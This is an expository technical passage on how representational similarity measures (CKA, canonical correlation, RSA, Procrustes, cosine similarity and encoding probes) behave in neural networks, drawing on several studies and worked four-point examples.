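Suppose a representation has three directions, with spreads of 10, 3 and 3. Erasing the two weaker directions hardly changes its CKA similarity to the original, but equalising the three spreads lowers it a lot. Canonical correlation falls a lot when the two directions are erased and hardly changes when the spreads are equalised. In CKA the strongest direction contributes $10^4 = 10{,}000$ and each of the others $3^4 = 81$, so the weaker directions have almost no influence on the score.

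Researchers have argued over which changes a measure should ignore. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, because the next layer of the network could undo any such map without altering the output (a linear probe could undo it too). Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, objected that such maps do affect training, and that the invariance becomes absurd when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. The truth experiments on Llama, for example, used 1,594 city statements and activations with 4,096 dimensions. Canonical correlation can combine that many dimensions to match any pattern across the statements, so it would normally report a perfect match between a layer of Llama and a table of random numbers. Even a rotation can lose information, because in some word vectors each axis has its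 own meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", which a rotation would destroy.

### Cosine similarity and principal-component plots

Many studies use a simpler tool, the cosine of the angle between two activations:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert}$$

Changing the lengths of two vectors or rotating the space doesn't change their cosine similarity, but moving the origin can. Adding the same large constant to one dimension of every activation makes them all point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine similarity between any two is close to 1.

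The sum on the right gives each dimension's contribution. Earlier work had found that random words look strangely alike in transformers, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this sum to find out where the similarity comes from. They ran 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens through four models with 768 dimensions per layer: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine between two random tokens was 0.98, and a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of it. In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension had an average value of 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call dimensions that dominate in this way "rogue dimensions".

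A constant offset would raise every cosine without changing which pairs are more alike than others, so they also checked the ranking. They removed the top dimension, recalculated the cosines and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. The new cosines explained 2.8% of the variance in XLNet's final layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's final layer, the new cosines explained 82% after one dimension was removed, but only 23% after three were removed. Cosines in these layers therefore depend mostly on a handful of the 768 dimensions.

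Timkey and van Schijndel fixed individual dimensions at zero and measured how much the predicted words changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of these rogue dimensions respond mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

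The remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against human similarity ratings, using four datasets with 4,577 word pairs. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the ratings in every model and at every layer except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also have a very large variance. Earlier studies had reported that the last layers of these models represent word meaning poorly, but after standardising, the later layers matched human ratings as well as the middle ones or better.

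However, standardising gives a dimension that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a great deal. It also makes the result depend on the axes, because it adjusts each neuron separately. Agreement with human ratings is good evidence that standardising helps when the question is about word meaning, but it would be a poor choice for measuring how much of the activations' variance some property accounts for.

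Principal-component plots have the opposite weakness from a standardised cosine, because they show only the two directions of greatest variance. Rotating or shifting the whole cloud of points leaves the plot unchanged, except that the axes may flip, but stretching the cloud in one direction can change which directions are plotted. To measure how much information the small components can carry, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, and trained a linear probe on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Removing 97% of the components, which left about 23 of 768, reduced accuracy from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information needed for the task was therefore outside the top 23 components, and a plot shows only the top two.

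### Do the scores track behaviour?

Ding and colleagues carried out that deletion to test the measures. They argue that a useful measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. They counted a change as noticeable if it was at least as large as the distance between corresponding layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted. Procrustes reached it at about 85%, when probe accuracy had dropped to 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when probe accuracy was 75%.

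PWCCA failed a different test. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the random initialisation had a larger effect than moving several layers within a network. CKA could distinguish the effect of a different initialisation from that of moving three layers, and Procrustes could do so at four or five layers.

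To make the comparison less dependent on intuition, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations, chose the one with the best performance as a reference, and checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be perfect:

| What varies | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
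|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

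Procrustes is never far behind the best measure, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it. The third row also complicates the case against PWCCA. It covers 100 BERT models trained on the same task from different seeds. They performed alike on ordinary examples but scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed was a fault in the earlier test, but it helped here. All three measures are close to useless in the last two rows. In the first two rows, performance is measured with a linear probe, so any flaw in the probe as a gauge of what the network has learned also affects the results for the measures.

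Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked instead for ways to alter a network's representations that would change CKA but preserve what the network does. They report that this was easy in many cases, and they urge caution with every measure of this kind. For example, if a fourth direction with a standard deviation of 20 is added to the cloud in the example above, and nothing later in the network reads from it, the output stays the same, but the formula gives a CKA of only 0.24 between the old and new representations. XLNet's rogue dimension, which has large values but a negligible effect on the predictions, is a similar case that occurs naturally.

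Researchers who join networks together fit a transformation that turns one network's activations into something the later layers of another can use, then check how well the combined network performs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that transformations which preserve performance can still lower CKA considerably. Maximising CKA wouldn't produce a good transformation either. Any rotation of the best-scoring solution has the same CKA, but most of the rotated versions would be useless to the later layers, whose weights are fitted to inputs along particular axes.

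*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares transformers of different sizes and random initialisations, all trained on an artificial language with a nested structure. The researchers followed the models over training and tested them on several kinds of new sentences. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the result depended on which activations the researchers compared.

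The broadest test so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures on 14 network architectures that process text, images or graphs. Two of its six tests check whether the scores follow differences in the networks' accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three others use groups of networks that ought to differ because of how the researchers trained them: on labels randomised to different degrees, on data with artificial shortcuts that give away the label, or with different amounts of distortion added to the data. A measure passes if it finds networks more similar within a group than across groups. The sixth test checks whether similarity declines with the distance between layers. For BERT on film reviews, the results included these:

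| Test | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Output difference | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Randomised labels | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Distorted data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

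The first two rows and the last row of the table are rank correlations, and the others score how well a measure separates the groups. The maximum in every row is 1. Jaccard similarity compares only which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but comes last on the other five tests in this table. On ResNet18, an image network, it scores 0.11 for ordering the layers. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

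How the data is prepared can also change the result. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether the activations are first scaled to the same overall size. On the test with randomised labels, the scaled version scores 0.49 for BERT and the unscaled one 0.86. Presumably the overall size of the activations reflects how much a network has memorised, and scaling removes that information. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what their networks learn, so a low score may sometimes mean that the groups did not differ internally in the way the test assumes. This is less of a concern in the test on output differences, where the researchers can measure the networks' disagreement directly. The best score in the table for that test is 0.54.

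### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow larger and learn from more data, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Much of the evidence came from 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and counted how often an item's nearest neighbours were the same in both spaces:

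$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$, with $k=10$. More capable language models agreed better with the vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that they are wider. For independent random activations with equal spread in every direction, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs. That gives 0.5 with as many dimensions as inputs and 0.89 with eight times as many, the most extreme ratio in their data. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the effect on them should be smaller. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every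 layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

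$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85, as expected, because two models of any width share only $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance, about 1% here. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on how close, and they propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to neighbourhoods. They say the global trend disappeared, which is a little strong for correlations of 0.45 and 0.39.

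Koepke and colleagues think that even the agreement on neighbours is coarser than it looks. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles, so two models will pick the same ones even if they organise cars differently. With millions of images available, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that work with the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger pool alone doesn't explain the drop. When the nearest 1% of the pool counted as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the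 pool grew.

Whether agreement rises with capability depends on the same choice. In a pool of one million, stronger language models still agreed better with the vision model on the nearest 1%, but no longer on the nearest ten. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so by this account Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues both measured agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures, using 500-word descriptions of photographs. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the level that two vision models reach with each other, while RSA, which reflects the full ordering of distances, reached 51 to 58%.

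The hypothesis can be defended against this criticism. An agreement of 0.008 is tiny, but chance would give less than 0.000001. Huh and colleagues expected captions to limit the agreement because they leave out much of what an image contains, and they predicted that models would become more alike, not that today's models would already match. Koepke and colleagues reply that longer captions increase the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, where it levels off well below the agreement between two vision models. They also tested newer language models and found that agreement with vision models had stopped rising with scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, though it partly kept rising with scores on two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction. However, they varied only the language models and kept the set of vision models fixed. Nobody in this dispute has yet shown what happens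 when both kinds of model improve together.

One theoretical argument implies that the choice of measure should eventually stop mattering. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks that solve the same hard task with no spare capacity. They prove that if a linear map (plus a constant shift) turns one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, then the individual neurons that the task relies on must also match, apart from their scale. A match at the last layer also implies a match at the earlier ones. For such networks, a lenient measure and a strict one would lead to the same conclusion. The proof doesn't cover the comparison that Huh and colleagues care about most, between vision models and language models, because those models learn different tasks. It is also unclear whether large trained networks have no spare capacity, since the dimension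 with by far the largest values in XLNet's final layer has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

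## When geometry and decoding must agree, and when they can part

Decoding probes and geometric measures can disagree about what a layer represents, even though they start from the same activations. An example with four points on a plane shows this.

### Four points and two properties

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and each input has property A, property B, both or neither. These four kinds of input are equally common. On the horizontal axis, activations average 5 for inputs with A and −5 for inputs without it. On the vertical axis, they average 0.5 for inputs with B and −0.5 for inputs without it. Within each kind of input, activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 on both axes.

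A linear probe decodes both properties almost perfectly. For B, it just checks whether the vertical coordinate is above zero. The four positions lie five standard deviations from that boundary, so the probe misclassifies about three points in ten million. Yet B accounts for only about 1% of the variance (0.25 out of 25.27), and A for nearly all the rest.

Researchers can score a property with RSA by correlating the real distances between inputs with an ideal set, in which the distance is 0 for two inputs that match on the property and 1 for two that differ. The table lists the six distances between the average positions, with their ranks in brackets. The last column is for a copy of the layer in which everything on the vertical axis, including noise, is ten times larger.

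| Pair of inputs | Differ in | Distance (rank) | Distance after the stretch (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties / A only | B | 1 (1.5) | 10 (2.5) |
| B only / neither | B | 1 (1.5) | 10 (2.5) |
| Both properties / B only | A | 10 (3.5) | 10 (2.5) |
| A only / neither | A | 10 (3.5) | 10 (2.5) |
| Both properties / neither | A and B | 10.05 (5.5) | 14.14 (5.5) |
| A only / B only | A and B | 10.05 (5.5) | 14.14 (5.5) |

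Tied distances share the average of their ranks. In the ideal set for either property, the two zeros therefore get rank 1.5 and the four ones get rank 4.5. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 and following the order of the table, the real distances become (−2, −2, 0, 0, 2, 2), the ideal ones for A become (−2, −2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the ideal ones for B become (1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1). The scores are

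$$\rho_A=\frac{12}{\sqrt{16\times 12}}\approx 0.87,\qquad \rho_B=\frac{-4+0+4}{\sqrt{16\times 12}}=0$$

B scores zero because pairs that differ only in B are the closest, while pairs that differ in both properties are the furthest apart, and the two effects cancel. Someone who relied on RSA would conclude that the layer represents A but not B.

After the stretch, both properties score 6/12, or 0.5, and each accounts for 49% of the variance. An ordinary linear probe does exactly as well as before once its vertical weight is divided by ten. The positions for B are now centered at ±5 with a standard deviation of 1, so the centers are still five standard deviations from the boundary.

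The stretch does matter to a regularised probe, which is penalised for large weights. To output +1 and −1 for B, a probe needs a vertical weight of 2 before the stretch and 0.2 after it. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is a hundred times larger before the stretch. This can change the probe's accuracy as well as its confidence. Suppose A and B match in 65% of the training inputs, and researchers fit a ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, with $\lambda=1$. Before the stretch, the probe for B puts some weight on the horizontal axis, where a small weight produces a large output. It mislabels about nine in ten of the inputs that have one property without the other, and its accuracy is about 54% on test data in which A and B are unrelated. After the stretch, with the same labels and the same $\lambda$, it makes almost no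 mistakes.

### When they must agree

If two layers have exactly the same distance between every pair of activations, then some combination of rotating, reflecting and shifting turns one cloud of points into the other. Every linear probe on one layer then has an equally accurate counterpart on the other. Any penalty on the length of the probe's weight vector is also the same, because rotating or reflecting a vector doesn't change its length. Every property is therefore equally decodable from both layers. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), a review of the same question in neuroscience, goes further and describes the geometry as capturing all the information available to linear and nonlinear decoders.

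This applies to the full set of distances together with the noise. In the four-point example, the gap between inputs with and without B is ten times the noise, both before and after the stretch, and the gap for A is a hundred times the noise. If RSA used distances measured in units of noise, the stretch would make no difference, but B would still score zero. The short distances show that B is decodable, since a gap of ten standard deviations is easy to detect. Ranking the distances and reducing them to one correlation removes that information.

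Real layers never match exactly, so a more useful question is what an approximate match implies. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several geometric measures are averages over decoding tasks. Take two networks with activations $X$ and $Y$ for the same $M$ inputs, and a task $z$, which is a list of one target value per input. The best readout weights for the first network maximise

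$$\frac{1}{M}z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G(X)\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w^*=\frac1M G(X)^{-1}X^\top z$$

The first term rewards outputs that match the targets, and $G$ sets the penalty. The same procedure gives weights $v^*$ for the other network. To measure how well the networks agree on this task, Harvey and colleagues multiply their outputs input by input and add up the results:

$$\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=z^\top K_XK_Y\,z,\qquad K_X=\frac1M X\,G(X)^{-1}X^\top$$

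They then average over many tasks. If the targets have unit variance and the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated, the average agreement is $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Dividing by the corresponding self-agreement scores gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and the choice of penalty determines which measure it is:

| What the penalty applies to | Resulting measure |
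|---|---|
| The size of the weights | Linear CKA |
| The size of the outputs | Mean squared canonical correlation |
| Both, as in ridge regression | GULP, a distance that averages the squared difference between the outputs |

The penalties explain why stretching changes CKA but not canonical correlation. For CKA, the readout weights are proportional to $X^\top z$, which for a balanced yes-or-no property points in the same direction as the difference in means. A direction with a large spread therefore produces large outputs and dominates the average. For canonical correlation, the readout is an ordinary least-squares fit, which compensates for the spread. Between the four points and their stretched copy, CKA is 0.71 and the mean squared canonical correlation is 1.

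Because these scores are averages, they don't constrain the result for any particular task. Suppose another network has the same four points but no vertical axis, so nothing can decode B from it. Its CKA with the original is still 0.99995, since weak directions hardly affect CKA. Conversely, the four points and their stretched copy have a CKA of only 0.71, although their readouts for A are perfectly proportional, as are their readouts for B.

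The assumption that targets for different inputs are uncorrelated also limits what the average means. Under this assumption, knowing the label of one sentence doesn't help predict the label of a near-identical one. The average is therefore taken over something like arbitrary labellings, much as in a control task, whereas a concept such as truth or sentiment usually gives similar sentences similar labels. Harvey and colleagues discuss relaxing the assumption. They also use linear regressions instead of classifiers as readouts, and they fit and compare them on the same inputs, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy on new inputs.

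To compare two networks on one property, they suggest calculating $z^\top K_XK_Yz$ for that property directly. They also give formulas for the tasks on which two networks agree most and least. The lowest agreement is less informative than it sounds, because it can never be positive. The activations are centred on zero, so a task that gives every input the same target always scores zero.

For the Procrustes distance $P$, Harvey and colleagues prove a pair of bounds. They first transform the activations according to the penalty, and if both tables are also scaled so that $K_X$ and $K_Y$ have a trace of 1, the bounds are

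$$\frac{P^4}{R}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}$$

where $R$ is the effective number of directions along which $K_X$ and $K_Y$ differ, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two networks' readouts are close on average. The reverse depends on $R$. An average squared difference of 0.04 between the outputs implies that $P^2$, which can range from 0 to 2, lies between 0.02 and 0.28 if $R$ is 2, but between 0.59 and 1.41 if $R$ is 50. Two layers can therefore have quite different shapes and still support similar readouts on average, provided that the difference is spread thinly over many directions.

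### One function, many geometries

As Raghu and colleagues argued, the next layer of a network can undo a stretch without altering the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this freedom in two-layer networks without any nonlinear step, which are simple enough to solve exactly. If the layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $Q$,

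$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The output is the same, but the hidden activations change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$. Their inner products, which determine the distances, stay the same for every input only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

Braun and colleagues derived every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task with the lowest possible error, for any data and training method. Most of these solutions barely constrain the hidden layer. In one demonstration, the network had to place items in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs optimal.

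In each of two smaller families of solutions, the training data alone determine the hidden layer's geometry, meaning how similar any two inputs are in that layer. One family has the smallest weights overall, and the other has the smallest combination of hidden activations and output weights. The two families generally have different geometries, so RSA between a network from each is imperfect even when both networks compute the same function.

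Braun and colleagues tested standard tools on networks whose weights drifted randomly through the set of solutions while the function stayed fixed. RSA scores involving unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start rapidly lost accuracy, although the layer still held the information in another form. They also used linear regression, a common test in neuroscience, to predict one network's activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which families the two networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

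Some pressure during training might still push networks towards one geometry. According to Braun and colleagues' proofs, neither doing well on new data nor resisting noise in the inputs is enough, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Resisting noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise and $n$ training inputs, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}\right)$$

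so large hidden activations and large output weights both make the network fragile. The four points illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that the network must output +1 or −1 for each property and that the positions for B lie at $\pm s$. The terms for B add up to $4s^2+1/s^2$, which is smallest when $s$ is about 0.71. The same is true of A, so the most robust network would give both properties the same spread, and each would have an RSA score of 0.5.

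The linear theory doesn't cover real networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. But they had to search deliberately for weights that did this. When the same network was trained in the usual way from small starting weights, its geometry followed the digit classes. The result shows that accurate predictions don't determine the geometry, but it doesn't show how much the geometry varies among networks trained in practice.

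A network's exact output probabilities constrain its representation more tightly than its top predictions do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that, like language models, score each possible output by taking the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that output. Earlier work had shown that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map relates their final activations, as long as the activations and the output vectors each span the whole space. An unregularised probe would therefore do equally well on both networks, though their RSA scores might differ.

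Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee breaks down when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose two image classifiers have two-dimensional final layers. In each, the output vectors for four categories point to the corners of a square. Going round the square, the order is cat, dog, car, lorry in the first network and cat, car, dog, lorry in the second. If the output vectors have length 10 and the activations have length 1, both networks give the correct category a probability of about 0.9999. They differ only in the tiny probabilities they give the other categories. For an image of a cat, the first network gives "dog" a higher probability than "car", and the second gives "car" a higher probability than "dog".

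RSA between these two layers is −0.5, and the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. A linear probe separates animals from vehicles perfectly in the first classifier but fails in the second, where cats and dogs occupy opposite corners and no straight line separates them from cars and lorries. The probe and the geometric measures both detect a real difference between the networks that is not visible in their behaviour.

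Nielsen and colleagues also found that some ordinary classifiers of small photographs had substantially different representations even though they performed similarly well, and they trace these differences to a mechanism like the one in their proof. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which is some reason to expect less of this variation in larger models.

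### One geometry, different functions

Two tasks can also share every activation and still differ in how they would change a network. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, studies what happens to the output layer when a model trains on each of two tasks. For one example with activation $a$ and error $e$ (the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones), the update is proportional to the product of every entry of $a$ with every entry of $e$. Sweeney compares two tasks by averaging

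$$(a\cdot a')^2\,(e\cdot e')^2$$

over pairs of examples, one from each task, and normalising the result. Suppose the tasks use separate sets of labels and neither produces errors on the other's labels. Then $e\cdot e'$ is always zero and the updates are perpendicular, even if the activations are identical. Any measure that uses only activations must give this pair of tasks the same score as a task compared with itself. It follows that no formula can recover the similarity of the updates from CKA.

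The proof is simple because the activations don't contain the missing information. A more practical test used language-model tasks that shared a prompt and differed only in the word for the correct answer. On these tasks, activation similarity picked the best task to transfer from 20% of the time, which is chance, while a measure that included the errors picked it 66.7% of the time. When the tasks differed in subject matter instead, measures based on activations alone were competitive. The theorem also concerns only the output layer, so it doesn't show that CKA is a poor guide to transfer in general.

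Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, looked at how the work is divided among individual neurons. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an extra objective that rewarded neurons preferring the same digit for responding alike. The ordinary networks had neurons with graded responses to many digits, and the others had clusters of specialists. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how similar each kind was to ordinary networks, with 20 random starting points per group:

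| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (variance matched) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the neurons' arrangement | 0.958 | 0.502 |

For the last row, each neuron is a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs, and the Gromov–Wasserstein method compares the shapes of the two clouds of neurons. "Encoding" in the paper's title refers to the arrangement of these points. The paper groups RSA and CKA with decoding because all three describe the population as a whole.

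Unsurprisingly, RSA, CKA and Procrustes missed the change. They are unaffected by rotations, and a rotation can turn a layer of specialised neurons into one in which every neuron responds to everything. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same point about brains, where differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. A linear probe would miss the change too. The change matters a great deal to someone tracing which neurons carry out a computation, but the evidence that it affects behaviour is weaker. On heavily blurred digits the ordinary networks scored 31.8% and the clustered ones 28.2%, but the extra training objective could have caused that difference in some other way.

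A second experiment by Bertram and colleagues comes closer to a conflict between geometry and decoding. Using recordings from the visual systems of mice, they compared small subsets of neurons with the full population. Some subsets covered the whole range of response types, while others came from a few groups of similar neurons. RSA and CKA scores were close to their maximum for both kinds of subset in nearly every dataset. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each response by the most similar known responses, sometimes did much worse on the subsets of similar neurons. For responses to striped patterns, its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

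### Do trained networks look like the four points?

The example of the four points matters in practice because training often gives equally important properties different spreads. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to report several unrelated features of an input at once and measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained.

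In their simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. A small network learned to report both without error on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly and hardly any trace of the hard feature. Anyone who saw only the plot would think the network did something much simpler than it did.

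Both features played the same role in this network, since each determined one output. Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the directions they had found. For each feature, they took the difference between the activation patterns with and without it and added multiples of that difference to the activations. This could flip every answer about the easy feature without changing any answer about the hard one. They could also flip the answers about the hard feature without changing those about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large, and this took a much smaller push. Similarly, in the four-point example, a shift of just over half a unit is enough to flip B, while flipping A takes just over five units. A property with little variance is therefore easier to disturb, but not necessarily less important.

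Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The rest seems to come from the different ways to compute a hard feature. A network can work out whether exactly one of two digits is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These methods produce different hidden activations. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues' *Representation biases* (2025) points out that all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers therefore also counted the variance explained by every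 possible combination of the four digits behind the hard feature. With this variance included, the gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. Some of the apparently missing variance was explained by intermediate steps that the label for the hard feature doesn't describe.

Factors besides difficulty also affected how much variance a feature explained. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network output both with perfect accuracy. In transformers that output features in sequence, earlier features tended to explain more variance. In other transformers that answered questions about English sentences, features with many possible answers, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than features with two, such as whether that noun was singular or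 plural.

These biases are too irregular for a standard correction. Among image networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, those without residual connections were biased towards colour, the easiest to learn. ResNets, which have residual connections, were biased towards shape, even though they also learned it last. In the networks for binary digits, moderate dropout combined with Adam, a common training algorithm, led to a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. Lampinen and colleagues worked with small networks and artificial tasks, so the size of such biases in a large language model is an open question. *Representation biases* nevertheless warns that RSA and PCA can lead researchers to focus on the representations of only some of the features a system uses.

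### Predicting the activations from the features

To find the variance that a feature explains, Lampinen and colleagues ran a regression from the feature to the activations, the reverse of a decoding probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, extend this to many features at once and call the result an encoding probe. They predict the activations from a full set of features, remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The error is the share of variance that remains unexplained on held-out data,

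$$\mathrm{UV}=\frac{SS_{\text{residual}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}=1-R^2,\qquad \text{contribution of }F=\mathrm{UV}(\text{all features except }F)-\mathrm{UV}(\text{all features})$$

For the four points, removing A raises the unexplained variance from almost nothing to 99%, while removing B raises it by one percentage point. After the stretch, removing either one raises it by 49 percentage points. An encoding probe therefore belongs with the geometric measures, despite its name, and can disagree with a decoding probe for the same reasons the other geometric measures can.

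Shen and colleagues found such disagreements in wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 transformer layers. With a decoding probe, they identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores aren't comparable, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. The higher score for speakers therefore doesn't show that the model represents them more strongly than sounds. With the encoding probe, phonetic features and acoustic features such as pitch each contributed more than speaker identity at every layer.

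The contrast was sharper in versions of the model that were trained further. In one trained to identify speakers, removing the speaker's identity from the features left almost all the variance in the upper layers unexplained, while removing the phonetic features made almost no difference. A probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline. The version trained for speech recognition showed the opposite pattern. Speaker identity contributed very little to the activations in its top layers, but a probe could still identify the speaker from them. These layers resemble the four points before the stretch, where one property dominates the geometry but a probe can still find the other. For privacy, the decoding result is what matters, because the speaker can be identified even when speaker identity accounts for little of the variance.

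An encoding probe can also help when two properties often occur together, as words and their parts of speech do. Shen and colleagues gave their encoding probe both grammatical features and a context-free vector for each word. In the text model BERT and in wav2vec2, the probe predicted the activations less well when either group was removed. The grammatical features therefore explained some of the activations that the word vectors did not, although the word vectors explained more.

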